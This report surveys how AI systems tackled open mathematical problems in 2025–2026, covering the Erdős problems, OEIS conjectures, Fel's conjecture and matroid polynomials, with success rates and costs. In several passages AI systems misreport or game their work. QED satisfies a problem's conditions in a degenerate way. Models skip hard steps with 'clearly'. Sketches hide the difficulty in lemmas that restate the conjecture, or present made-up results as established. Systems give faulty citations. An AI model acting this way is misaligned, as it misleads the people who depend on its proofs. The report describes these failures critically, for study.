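For example, *e* = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … The terms up to 1/*N*! have a common denominator of *N*!, and the remaining terms add up to less than 1/(*N* · *N*!). Once *N* reaches *q*, this remainder is below the limit, so *e* cannot equal *p*/*q*.

In problem 1051, the product *P*ₙ = *b*₁*b*₂…*b*ₙ is a common denominator for all the fractions before the *n*th. Write *R*ₙ for the remainder from the *n*th fraction on. If the total is *p*/*q*, Mahler's criterion gives

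*R*ₙ ≥ 1/(*qP*ₙ)

The proof uses this inequality twice, first to show that a rational total would rule out large leaps. The remainder *R*ₙ starts with 1/(*b*ₙ*b*ₙ₊₁), which is at most half of 1/*b*ₙ₊₁. Each later fraction 1/(*b*ₖ*b*ₖ₊₁) is at most 1/*b*ₖ − 1/*b*ₖ₊₁, and when these differences are added up, nearly everything cancels and leaves at most 1/*b*ₙ₊₁. So *R*ₙ is at most 3/(2*b*ₙ₊₁). Since it is also at least 1/(*qP*ₙ),

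*b*ₙ₊₁ ≤ (3/2)*qP*ₙ

Each term is at most a fixed multiple of the product of all the terms before it, so *P*ₙ₊₁ is at most a constant times *P*ₙ². The 2ⁿ-th root of *P*ₙ can therefore rise only by factors that shrink quickly towards 1, so it converges. Because *b*ₙ = *P*ₙ/*P*ₙ₋₁, the 2ⁿ-th root of *b*ₙ also has a limit, *L*. The limit for *P*ₙ is then *L*², and *L* is greater than 1 by the growth condition.

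The irregular sequences have already been handled. If the total is rational, *b*ₙ behaves roughly like *L*^(2ⁿ) and *P*ₙ like *L*^(2·2ⁿ). The remainder *R*ₙ is about as large as its first fraction, 1/(*b*ₙ*b*ₙ₊₁), which is roughly 1/*L*^(3·2ⁿ). But the second use of Mahler's criterion requires *R*ₙ to be at least about 1/*L*^(2·2ⁿ), which is far larger. This is a contradiction, so the total is irrational. The full proof makes "roughly" precise by working with a number slightly smaller than *L*.

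Barreto later formalized the solution in Lean, which settles any doubt about its validity left by the graders' dispute. Feng and colleagues describe the problem as "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. The proof's main ingredients are classical, but they could not find an earlier human argument that it appeared to copy as a whole. People working with the same AI systems then generalized the result in a research paper.

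### Problem 652, which a published theorem already settled

Problem 652 comes from a paper by Erdős published in 1997. Given *n* points in the plane, each point has a count of the different distances from it to the others. Erdős asked whether, if *k* of the points have counts below some multiple of √*n*, that multiple must grow without limit as *k* increases.

It does, and the proof takes about a page. The first step is to draw circles around each of the *k* points, one for every distance in that point's count. Any other point lies on one circle around each of the *k* centres, so there are at least *k*(*n* − *k*) cases of a point lying on a circle. A theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998 limits how many such cases a given number of points and circles can produce. If the multiple of √*n* is small, there are too few circles to produce that many cases. The calculation shows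 that the multiple must be at least a constant times the fourth root of *k*.

All the difficult mathematics was in Pach and Sharir's theorem, which was published a year after the problem, but nobody had connected the two before Aletheia did. Aletheia cited the theorem as a 1992 result that the team could not find, and it got the exponents in the formula wrong. The team corrected both errors. The argument also works with the wrong exponents, so the mistake affected how fast the multiple provably grows but not the answer to Erdős's question. The solution that outsiders got from GPT-5.2 Pro around the same time used a different theorem, published in 2021.

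### The two partial solutions

Problem 654 is also about distances between points. If no four of the *n* points lie on a circle, must some point have close to *n* different distances to the others? Erdős thought this was "perhaps too optimistic". Aletheia found a counterexample by putting half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ, for a range of large values of *k*.

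A circle crosses each axis at most twice, so if four of these points lay on one circle, two would be on each axis. By a theorem from school geometry, a power of 3 would then have to equal a power of 2, which is impossible. Each point on one axis is equally far from both points in any mirror-image pair on the other axis. This halves the number of different distances from it to the points on the other axis, so every point has fewer than three quarters of *n* different distances to the other points.

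This counterexample answered the question as Bloom's site stated it. Elsewhere, Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which the counterexample does not meet. Aletheia also identified that version and tried it, but its answer was wrong, so the team counted the solution as partial.

Problem 1040 is about polynomials whose roots all lie in a given set of complex numbers. Each polynomial has a region where its absolute value is less than 1, and the problem concerns how small the area of that region can be. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors asked whether the set's transfinite diameter, a standard measure of its size, determines the answer.

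Aletheia showed that it does not by comparing two sets whose transfinite diameter is zero. For the first, which lies between 0 and 1 on the number line, the area is never less than π/4. The second consists of two clusters, and the area can be as small as one likes if they are far enough apart. For the second part of the problem, Aletheia relied on a published theorem that applies only under extra assumptions, and the team rejected that half of the answer.

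### What the researchers concluded

In the paper on Aletheia's design, Feng and colleagues rate the significance of their results from 0 to 4. They put Problems 652, 654 and 1040 at level 0, meaning results suitable for a student olympiad or a doctoral student's exercises. They put Problem 1051 at level 1, meaning a new result that falls short of a research paper.

The proofs mostly support the researchers' view that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The researchers also find it plausible that people found even the four apparently new answers years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and didn't think them worth publishing. That is a guess, and it is least convincing for Problem 1051, because earlier work on such sums doesn't answer the full question.

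The team's other main conclusion, which surprised them, was that the "lengthiest and most arduous step" was finding out whether a correct solution was already in print and whether it answered the question Erdős had intended. They finished the quick round of grading less than two weeks after Aletheia's run ended, but were still reclassifying answers on 5 February.

The success rates are from December 2025, when Aletheia ran on a substantially weaker model than the one its developers had by January. Some of the problems solved since then are not obscure. The 68 harder problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* were all open in August 2026, and Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed 17 of them as solved by the end of October.

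## Has this worked outside Erdős's list?

Erdős's problems are convenient for testing AI systems because most take only a few lines to state, and they are all on one website where a community checks the answers. In 2026, several groups also tried AI systems on questions from algebra, probability, geometry and the study of fluids, some taken directly from a specialist's current research. The systems answered a fair number, but only one of these groups reported how many questions it had tried.

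### One agent for the proof, another for Lean

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that worked on a question in algebra. Rethlas looked for an informal proof, and Archon then formalized it.

D. D. Anderson posed the question in 2014. It concerns rings, which are systems, such as the whole numbers, where one can add, subtract and multiply. An ideal, such as the multiples of 5, is a part of a ring that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member. Anderson's rings are local, meaning one ideal, *m*, contains every other ideal except the whole ring. They are also Noetherian, a standard condition that keeps ideals from being too complicated. The powers *m*², *m*³ and so on are ever smaller ideals inside *m*.

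A ring is weakly quasi-complete if every sequence of ideals, each inside the one before and with only zero in common, eventually gets inside *m*ᵏ for every *k*. It is quasi-complete if every sequence of ideals, each inside the one before, eventually gets inside *I* + *m*ᵏ for every *k*, where *I* is the part the ideals share. Anderson asked whether the weaker condition implies the stronger one.

The team gave Rethlas the question and asked it to explore both answers. Rethlas first searched the literature and found an easier target, a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. A quotient is what remains of a ring when everything in some ideal is treated as zero. Every quotient of a quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete, so such a ring cannot be quasi-complete. Rethlas then drafted three plans, two of which failed. During these attempts it used Matlas,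 which searches 13.6 million mathematical statements by meaning, and found a theorem by Jensen that suggested a fourth plan.

Completing a ring means adding the limits it lacks, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Jensen's theorem identifies which complete rings *T* are completions of a ring *A* that has unique factorization into primes and another property that makes it weakly quasi-complete. For *T*, Rethlas chose the ring of power series in *x*, *y* and *z* with the rule *x*² = *yz*. Factorization in *T* is not unique, because *x* · *x* and *y* · *z* are the same element. Because of this difference between the rings, some element *a* is prime in *A* but not in *T*. The quotient of *A* by the multiples of *a* is not weakly quasi-complete, so the answer to Anderson's question is no.

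All this took about 45 minutes. Mathematicians had written a lot about completions, but Ju and colleagues think someone without expertise in the area would have struggled to find Jensen's theorem, because it has no obvious connection to Anderson's question. As with Erdős problem 652, much of the achievement was connecting the question to a published theorem.

Archon took much longer. It divided the proof into files and wrote each statement in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. One agent then filled the gaps. When it got stuck, a second agent with a fresh context reviewed the problem and gave it a revised task. The developers separated these roles after noticing that a single agent was more likely to abandon a hard lemma once its context filled with failed attempts. When the informal proof left something out, Archon could ask another language model for an argument. At the end, it confirmed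 that the whole project compiled without `sorry` or extra axioms.

The proof has 19,448 lines of Lean in 42 files, partly because Archon also had to formalize results from six earlier papers. The formalization took about 80 hours, more than a hundred times as long as finding the informal proof. Ju and colleagues estimate that an expert writes 150 to 250 lines a day, so a proof of this length would take an expert several months. Archon used about 70% of a week's allowance on each of three $200-a-month subscriptions, which is worth roughly $100.

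People chose the problem, downloaded papers that were behind paywalls, and reviewed a short formal version of the theorem. A separate program compared that version with Archon's. People gave no mathematical advice in the main run. In a side experiment, they copied the unfinished project and gave one copy a written outline of the remaining proof. That copy finished in 2 hours 12 minutes and the other in 3 hours 43 minutes. Archon did not follow the route in the outline but did use some of its intermediate results. With only one comparison, the difference could be partly luck.

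### Eighteen projects from working mathematicians

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how often such a system fails. They asked seven experts or groups of experts for research projects that had no known solution and would be worth publishing if solved. Their system, also called QED, received only the problem statements and solved five of the 18 projects.

| Field | Projects | Solved | Approximate cost of each solved project |
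|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10 | 2 | $1,000 and $200 |
| Fluid equations | 3 | 1 | $600 |
| Algebraic geometry | 2 | 1 | $100 |
| Operator algebras | 2 | 0 | – |
| Inverse problems | 1 | 1 | $50 |

The costs add up to $1,950, but they leave out the 13 failures, so the real price of a solution was higher.

The $200 problem is about a lamplighter who walks at random along an endless row of lamps. At each step he randomly sets the lamp beside him on or off, moves one place, and randomly sets the lamp there. Two lamplighters start two places apart, with all the lamps off. The longer they walk, the harder it is to tell from the lamps and a lamplighter's position where he started. QED proved that after *t* steps the difference between the two lamplighters' probability distributions is within a constant factor of 1/√*t*. The expert who supplied the problem rated it as PhD-level work.

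QED's design came from watching language models fail at research problems. Models often dropped a strategy as soon as one step became difficult, so in QED's mode for harder problems one agent plans the proof and another writes it. After a failure, a third agent decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again. Models also tended to prove the easy parts at length and pass over the hard ones with words like "clearly", so QED makes the model mark each original step and write it out in full. When the researchers removed this rule on the two probability problems, the model worked out the easier half of the answer and only sketched the harder half. They also gave each of these problems to GPT-5.5 Pro five times without QED, and none of the ten attempts produced a complete proof.

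The experts checked the results by reading them. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was the checker, it accepted 17 of 214 draft proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to rule out an error rate above 10% among the proofs it accepts.

Two of the five successes need qualifying. In algebraic geometry, the expert already had an unpublished proof, though QED found a different one. In the project on inverse problems, where the goal is to infer causes from observed data, QED's first answer satisfied the stated conditions in a degenerate way, much like the trivial solutions to Erdős problem 728. After the experts tightened the conditions and told it to continue, QED solved the problem they had meant to pose.

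The failures include some well-known hard problems. One is whether the typical distance from the start of a three-dimensional random walk that never visits the same point twice grows faster than the square root of the number of steps. Both operator-algebra projects were also famous in their field. The five projects in algebraic geometry and fluid equations all came from the experts' own current research, and QED solved two of them. The kind of problem may have mattered more than the field, though with such small numbers this is only a hint. Like older neglected problems, the newer questions had been worked on by few people, because hardly anyone knew of them yet.

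### Fel's conjecture, with the Lean proof first

Suppose stamps come in values of 3 and 5. The totals they cannot make are 1, 2, 4 and 7. The possible totals form a numerical semigroup, and the four missing numbers are its gaps. Some totals arise in more than one way. For example, 15 is both five 3s and three 5s. Algebraists record such coincidences in numbers called degrees of syzygies, which appear as exponents in the numerator when one writes the possible totals as a fraction:

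1 + *z*³ + *z*⁵ + *z*⁶ + *z*⁸ + … = (1 − *z*¹⁵) / ((1 − *z*³)(1 − *z*⁵))

Leonid Fel studied a sequence of quantities *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂, … built from powers of these degrees. In 2022 he conjectured a formula for all of them in terms of the gaps and the starting numbers. According to the formula, *K*₀ is the number of gaps plus (*s* − 1)/2, where *s* is the sum of the starting numbers. For 3 and 5, which have four gaps, that is 4 + 7/2 = 7.5. Calculating *K*₀ directly from the degree 15 gives the same value, 15² / (3 × 5 × 2) = 7.5. Fel had calculated the first four quantities directly but had no proof for the rest.

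Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) proved the formula in February in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, using AxiomProver, a system their company, Axiom Math, was developing. They gave it the conjecture in ordinary language, with the necessary definitions. AxiomProver wrote a Lean version of the statement and then a complete Lean proof. The team used the Lean proof to write a readable one that doesn't depend on the code. The readable proof turns the gaps and the degrees into generating functions, which are series whose coefficients hold the numbers of interest, and then derives the formula by algebra.

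Much of the earlier work was Fel's own, although a recent paper had proved two related conjectures. The proof is short, and AxiomProver had all the definitions it needed, so the case tests proof-writing more than literature search. Because AxiomProver also wrote the formal statement, Lean's check of the proof doesn't show that the statement matches Fel's. Mathematicians who don't know Lean can use the readable version to check whether it does.

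### Rethlas and the matroid polynomials

Rethlas's next case was a well-studied problem rather than a neglected one. A matroid records which subsets of a collection are independent, for example which sets of vectors contain no vector that can be built from the others. In 2016, Elias, Proudfoot and Wakefield defined the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of a matroid. They conjectured that its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its neighbours. A year later, Gedeon, Proudfoot and Young made the stronger conjecture that all the polynomial's zeros are real and negative. Over the next decade, mathematicians proved one or both of these properties for several families of matroids.

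According to Liu, one of Rethlas's developers, the prompt contained only the definition of the polynomial and an instruction to prove or disprove the claim about its zeros. Like Aletheia, Rethlas writes and checks drafts in a loop, which ends only when the checking agent finds no errors or gaps. The writing agent carries notes on failed attempts from one round to the next. It can search the literature only in every second round, so that it also spends time working from scratch.

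Rethlas produced a counterexample after 4 hours and 59 minutes. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not finish the problem when Liu's team ran it in a web chat at its strongest setting.

Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal*, turned this counterexample into a general method. One of their examples starts with the 131,071 nonzero strings of seventeen 0s and 1s, treated as vectors, and deletes 652 of them. Of the deleted vectors, 63 fill a six-dimensional subspace (apart from zero). Cheng and Liu chose the other 589 so that they create no further deleted subspaces of two or more dimensions. They proved that the polynomial of the remaining matroid simply counts the deleted subspaces of each dimension:

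1 + 652*t* + 651*t*² + 1395*t*³ + 651*t*⁴ + 63*t*⁵ + *t*⁶

The coefficients fall from 652 to 651 and then rise to 1,395, which both conjectures rule out. Rethlas refuted only the conjecture in its prompt. Cheng and Liu refuted the other and supplied the general theorem and a geometric explanation.

Liu also lists Rethlas results from a published collection of problems in commutative algebra, from a list by the analyst Haïm Brezis, and from *p*-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory. Another question, about algebraic groups, came from the mathematician Brian Conrad and had apparently never appeared in print. Rethlas answered it correctly in 44 minutes, but with a faulty citation. Its instructions required it to quote in full every theorem it used, and the one it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a survey whose version of the theorem lacks the part the proof relies on.

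### Which fields do the solved problems come from?

Lists of successes like Liu's don't show how fields compare. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 records of open problems from 62 sources, and a separate set of 110 mathematical problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026. Only 40 of the solved problems came from Erdős's list, while 16 came from the Kourovka Notebook, 13 from Wikipedia or the Formal Conjectures collection, and 41 from elsewhere.

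Group theory and number theory have the most solved problems, with 19 each, followed by graph theory with 14, analysis with 13, and geometry and topology with 12. Combinatorics is larger than it appears here, because Yao and colleagues divide it among graph theory and two other headings. According to the published solutions, an AI system supplied the key mathematics in 55 of the 110 cases, and 41 of those date from July or later. The totals by field don't show where AI did best, because they also count the cases not credited to AI. They also include famous problems such as the Jacobian conjecture.

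Yao and colleagues then tested seven agents on 40 of these solved problems, giving them three hours per problem to produce a Lean proof. Without internet access, the best agent solved seven. Some agents stopped within minutes, and the best score came only after the researchers kept telling them to continue. With internet access, the best score was 27, but in nearly all the successful attempts the agent had looked up a published solution. Many of the 40 problems are important conjectures, so the low scores are not surprising, but they show that a single short run of a standard agent seldom reproduces such results.

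Accounts of AI mathematics, including this one so far, are full of combinatorics and number theory, perhaps because these fields suit current models. Liu describes combinatorics as heavy on technique and without a central theme, whereas some areas of topology depend on pictures that are hard to put into rigorous words. A model that can quickly try many techniques should do better at combinatorics. The solution to Erdős problem 728, which combined standard tools, fits this idea. Formal checking may add to the advantage, because Mathlib covers some fields better than others. When Ju and colleagues tested Archon on two of ten research problems, they chose the two partly because Mathlib had the necessary background.

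Alternatively, combinatorics and number theory may have better lists of problems. The best evidence is group theory, which ties for the most problems among the 110. Most of its problems come from the Kourovka Notebook, which group theorists have kept up for decades. Yao and colleagues found some of their solved problems by comparing successive editions of such lists. A good list therefore gives AI systems more problems to try and makes each solution easier to count.

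The figures for number theory support the same conclusion. It makes up about 25% of the mathematical records in the larger collection but only 17% of the solved problems, so it is not over-represented among the solutions. The comparison is rough because the larger collection contains duplicates and many problems whose status nobody has checked.

Better lists probably explain much of the pattern, but there may also be a real difference in ability. The two explanations are hard to separate because a problem that fits into one sentence is easier to list, translate into Lean and give to a model. The results in commutative algebra and fluid equations show that AI systems can solve problems in other fields, though not how often. Adamczewski's tests on OEIS conjectures count every attempt, but they cover mostly one kind of mathematics. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the same system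 equally obscure problems from several fields, with the same budget for each, and publish all the failures.

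## What share of neglected conjectures can AI settle, and at what cost?

An announcement that an AI system has solved an open problem shows that AI can do this, but not how often it succeeds, because the number of attempts is missing. Twenty solutions might come from 40 attempts or from 4,000. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also complained that people often leave out how much computing they paid for, how much a mathematician guided the system, and how much of the solution was already published.

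According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. Hobbyists' results don't fill the gap, because nobody counts their attempts. A community wiki logs AI contributions to Erdős problems, but these vary widely in kind. *From Solvers to Research* reports that by the end of June 2026 the wiki listed formalizations for 184 problems, literature searches for 77, and fewer cases of AI working alone.

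Google DeepMind's results from running Aletheia on 700 problems include the failures, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs. For some of the 13, Aletheia found the answer in an existing paper, and some of the 700 problems were open only in the sense that the database listed them as open.

A published list of problems may not give a usable success rate either. Epoch AI removes each problem from its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems once somebody solves it, so later models are tested on a different set. The problems also require finding concrete objects that a short program can check, such as a polynomial with a certain property, and some of these objects may not exist.

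Four studies avoid most of these difficulties. In each, the researchers chose the problems beforehand, let an AI system work on all of them without mathematical help, accepted only Lean proofs or disproofs, and reported how many problems it failed to settle. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on conjectures from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski gave the same conjectures to simpler agents. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested their own simple agent on open statements from the Formal Conjectures collection. Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI on the 68 harder problems Bloom had picked.

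| Study | Problems | System | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements from Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| Adamczewski | The same 492 | Plain agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) |
| Adamczewski | A random 100 of the 492 | Plain agent, Claude Fable 5 | 44 (44%) |
| Moalla and colleagues | 236 open statements from several lists | h1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 (3.4%) |
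| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 Erdős problems chosen as interesting and hard | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 (3%) |

The models and budgets differ from row to row, but the choice of problems probably affects the results most. The strongest model in the table settled only 3% of the hard Erdős problems, while an older model settled 30% of the OEIS conjectures on a smaller budget.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its population of partial proofs

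AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states the conjecture, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file in small steps. After each edit, Lean reports any errors and the model tries to fix them. Tsoukalas and colleagues call a file that still has gaps a sketch. The model can pass a gap to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report that it failed.

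Ten copies of this prover run in parallel and share a database of sketches. The system imitates evolution, in which better candidates leave more descendants, so it needs a way to judge which sketches are better. Lean is little help here because it only accepts or rejects a finished proof, with no partial credit. A cheaper model therefore ranks sketches, seven at a time, by clarity, plausibility and originality. It is instructed to prefer sketches whose gaps are routine and to mark down those that leave out the main idea.

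The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. When a prover needs a sketch to work on, the system picks one of the 64 highest-rated sketches, giving a bonus to those that provers have seldom tried. Without the bonus, all ten provers might work on variations of one promising idea that ultimately fails.

Erdős problem 125 illustrates how the parts work together. Let *A* be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …), and let *B* be the numbers that do so in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether there is a fixed percentage above zero such that, for every large enough *N*, the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least that share of the whole numbers up to *N*.

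In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues give as an example, the model's answer was no, and it divided the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one. The model classed the remaining lemma as too big and split it up. The first new piece was to find powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, and the second was to show that the sums leave a gap there.

Suppose 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are both close to *N*. The largest member of *A* below 3ᵏ is about *N*/2, and the largest member of *B* below 4ᵐ is about *N*/3, so there is a gap with no sums between about 5*N*/6 and *N*. AlphaProof proved the new pieces, and the full argument uses such gaps inductively to show that the share of integers that are sums keeps dropping towards zero.

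The researchers ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements in the Formal Conjectures collection and gave up on a statement after 3,000 editing sessions. The system succeeded on nine, two of which were parts of problem 12, a problem from 1970 that several papers had addressed.

The 2.5% is a share of the 353 statements, many of which are parts or variants of a problem, so the share of whole problems is harder to work out. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems and count only four of those (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. For problem 138, the system proved a variant that Erdős had also posed, but the main question stayed open.

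Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of failures. Often the model had put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the conjecture in slightly different words. It kept doing this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on made-up results that the model described as established. A tired reader could miss either fault in an informal proof, but in Lean both leave a visible `sorry`, so neither can pass for a proof.

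### The same OEIS conjectures with a plain agent

Adamczewski built a much simpler agent in August 2026 and named the resulting test OEIS Open. The agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and money it has left. It has no population of sketches, no ratings and no AlphaProof. Each model got one attempt at each of the 492 conjectures, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus had. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%.

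Some of this improvement came from newer models. Opus 4.8 appeared about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 appeared about two months after it. The solutions were also counted differently. The DeepMind team had people review its 44 solutions to confirm that the Lean statements were right. Adamczewski used the statements as given and thinks a few are probably mistranslated, which tends to make them easier to settle.

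Adamczewski raised the limit to $200 for a random sample of 100 conjectures and added two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They settled 44% and 43%, only a few points more than the best of the older models on the same sample. With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the test can't rank the top models. If the 44% rate held for the full set, about 216 conjectures would be settled.

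The solved conjectures range in difficulty from exercises to serious work. For $3, a model proved a 2011 conjecture that the proper divisors of any even perfect number *n* have exactly *n* different sums. For example, the proper divisors of 6 are 1, 2 and 3, and adding one or more of them gives every number from 1 to 6.

Another conjecture, from 2025, concerns the remainders of squares. Dividing 1², 2², …, 7² by 7 leaves remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. The conjecture is that for any *n*, the corresponding total is at most (*n*² − 1)/2, which is 24 when *n* = 7. The proof cost $86 and uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet *L*-series, which students usually meet in a graduate number theory course. The third success, which cost $56, disproved a 2013 conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun that a certain inequality about the numbers 2ᵏ − *k* holds for every *n*. The model showed that the inequality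 fails at *n* = 550,172.

Most of these conjectures seem to be neglected. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. Where an entry lists papers, they may discuss the sequence without mentioning the conjecture.

But the 492 are not typical of neglected conjectures, or even of those in the OEIS. To select them from its larger collection, the DeepMind team told Gemini to pick interesting ones that were not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. The success rate on the rest could well be lower.

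Adamczewski also tried two other setups on the sample of 100. One gave the agent an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The other let the agent delegate work to copies of itself, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. Neither made a difference to the share of conjectures settled.

The result for the library is a little surprising, since several of Aletheia's and Rethlas's successes depended on finding the right paper. Perhaps little of the literature is relevant to these conjectures. Many of the printed proofs are long but fairly standard calculations with binomial coefficients and remainders, using methods a strong model has already learned.

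### Simple loops against elaborate searches

Adamczewski concluded that it may be better to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. His comparison with AlphaProof Nexus alone can't establish this, because both the models and the agents differed. Two other experiments kept the model the same.

Tsoukalas and colleagues retested the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had settled, using a stripped-down version of the system. In this version, separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file, read Lean's error messages and leave notes on what they learned for the next session. To the researchers' surprise, it solved all nine. Across the six statements they compared in detail, the full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other four.

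If anything, this comparison favored the full system, because it used only statements that the full system had already solved. The simple version might have solved some of the other 344, but the researchers didn't try it on them. They planned the large run when simple loops did poorly on competition problems, and they think stronger models have since made the full system's extra components less useful.

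In the second experiment, from Meta, Moalla and colleagues built an agent called h1 that also runs in a loop. The model edits a Lean file for a limited number of turns and submits it to a checker. If the checker rejects the file, a model summarizes what has been proved so far and which approaches failed. The agent then continues from the same file, with the summary replacing the long transcript, until a proof passes or the money runs out.

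Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. On five of them, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and three attempts with its stripped-down version reached 75.4% at $191.

These costs exclude searches that ended without a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included those searches for h1, one long attempt was still cheaper than several shorter ones. The long attempt cost an average of $138 per problem, while doing at least as well with three shorter attempts cost $202. At higher budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

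The sixth statement was problem 125, which the full AlphaProof Nexus can solve. All sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended with Lean running out of time. So the elaborate search still has an advantage on at least one hard problem, and five problems are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

Even in a simple loop, design affects how many problems get solved. The general coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, solved 63 of 100 algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or beyond. It solved 73 when it had h1's instructions and Lean tools, and h1 itself solved 83 with the same model. Part of the difference is that Claude Code can stop early, while h1 keeps working after every rejection.

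Instructions mattered most on open problems. On the six Erdős statements, one attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt. The detailed instructions include one not to give up because a problem is open. This fits what Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had noticed with GPT-5.2, but the two prompts differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to that instruction.

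With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 78 of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures that already had informal solutions, but only 8 of 236 that were still open. The eight include three OEIS conjectures, two from a list in graph theory and one about quantum states. Some solutions to the 100 may have been in the model's training data, but a simpler explanation for most of the gap is that the problems people have already solved are generally easier. In any case, a high score on solved research problems is a poor guide to performance on open ones.

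### Sixty-eight problems that are not neglected

By contrast, most of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, had received a great deal of attention over the past few decades. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. He estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

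Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126, for $218 and $247. Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair from a set of *n* different whole numbers. Astra proved that, however the numbers are chosen, the count of these primes eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log *n* as *n* grows.

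With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. But Astra solved both problems repeatedly, succeeding in all six attempts at problem 74 and all four at problem 126. These counts include the two original successes and further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up.

Astra also disproved problem 1, but this did not count as a third success because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. The two therefore counted only solutions that cost no more than $300 at the true prices.

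Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns how small *N* can be if *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* are chosen so that no two different subsets have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, with *N* equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there are sets with *N* below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

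The scores may understate what the models can do in ordinary mathematics, because a model has to write its argument in Lean within the same budget. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, the informal disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the standard library lacked. OEIS conjectures rarely need so much background, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

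Epoch AI's running list had 17 solved problems at the end of October, a quarter of the set and far more than 3%. But the list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so the total number of attempts is unknown, as it is for other announcements. The 17 solutions do show that one $300 attempt per problem missed several that were within reach.

### What one success costs

Researchers often report the cost of successful attempts. On OEIS Open, the conjectures that Opus 4.8 settled cost an average of $10 each. But someone trying to settle neglected conjectures also has to pay for the failures, because they can't know in advance which attempts will work. If each of the 345 failures used its full $50 budget, the failures cost $17,250. With about $1,470 for the 147 successes, the total is about $18,720, or about $127 per success.

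On FrontierMath Erdős, 68 attempts at $300 each cost $20,400 and produced two successes, or $10,200 per success. This is about 80 times the cost per success for the OEIS conjectures. Because the estimate is based on only two successes, the true cost could easily be a third as large or several times larger.

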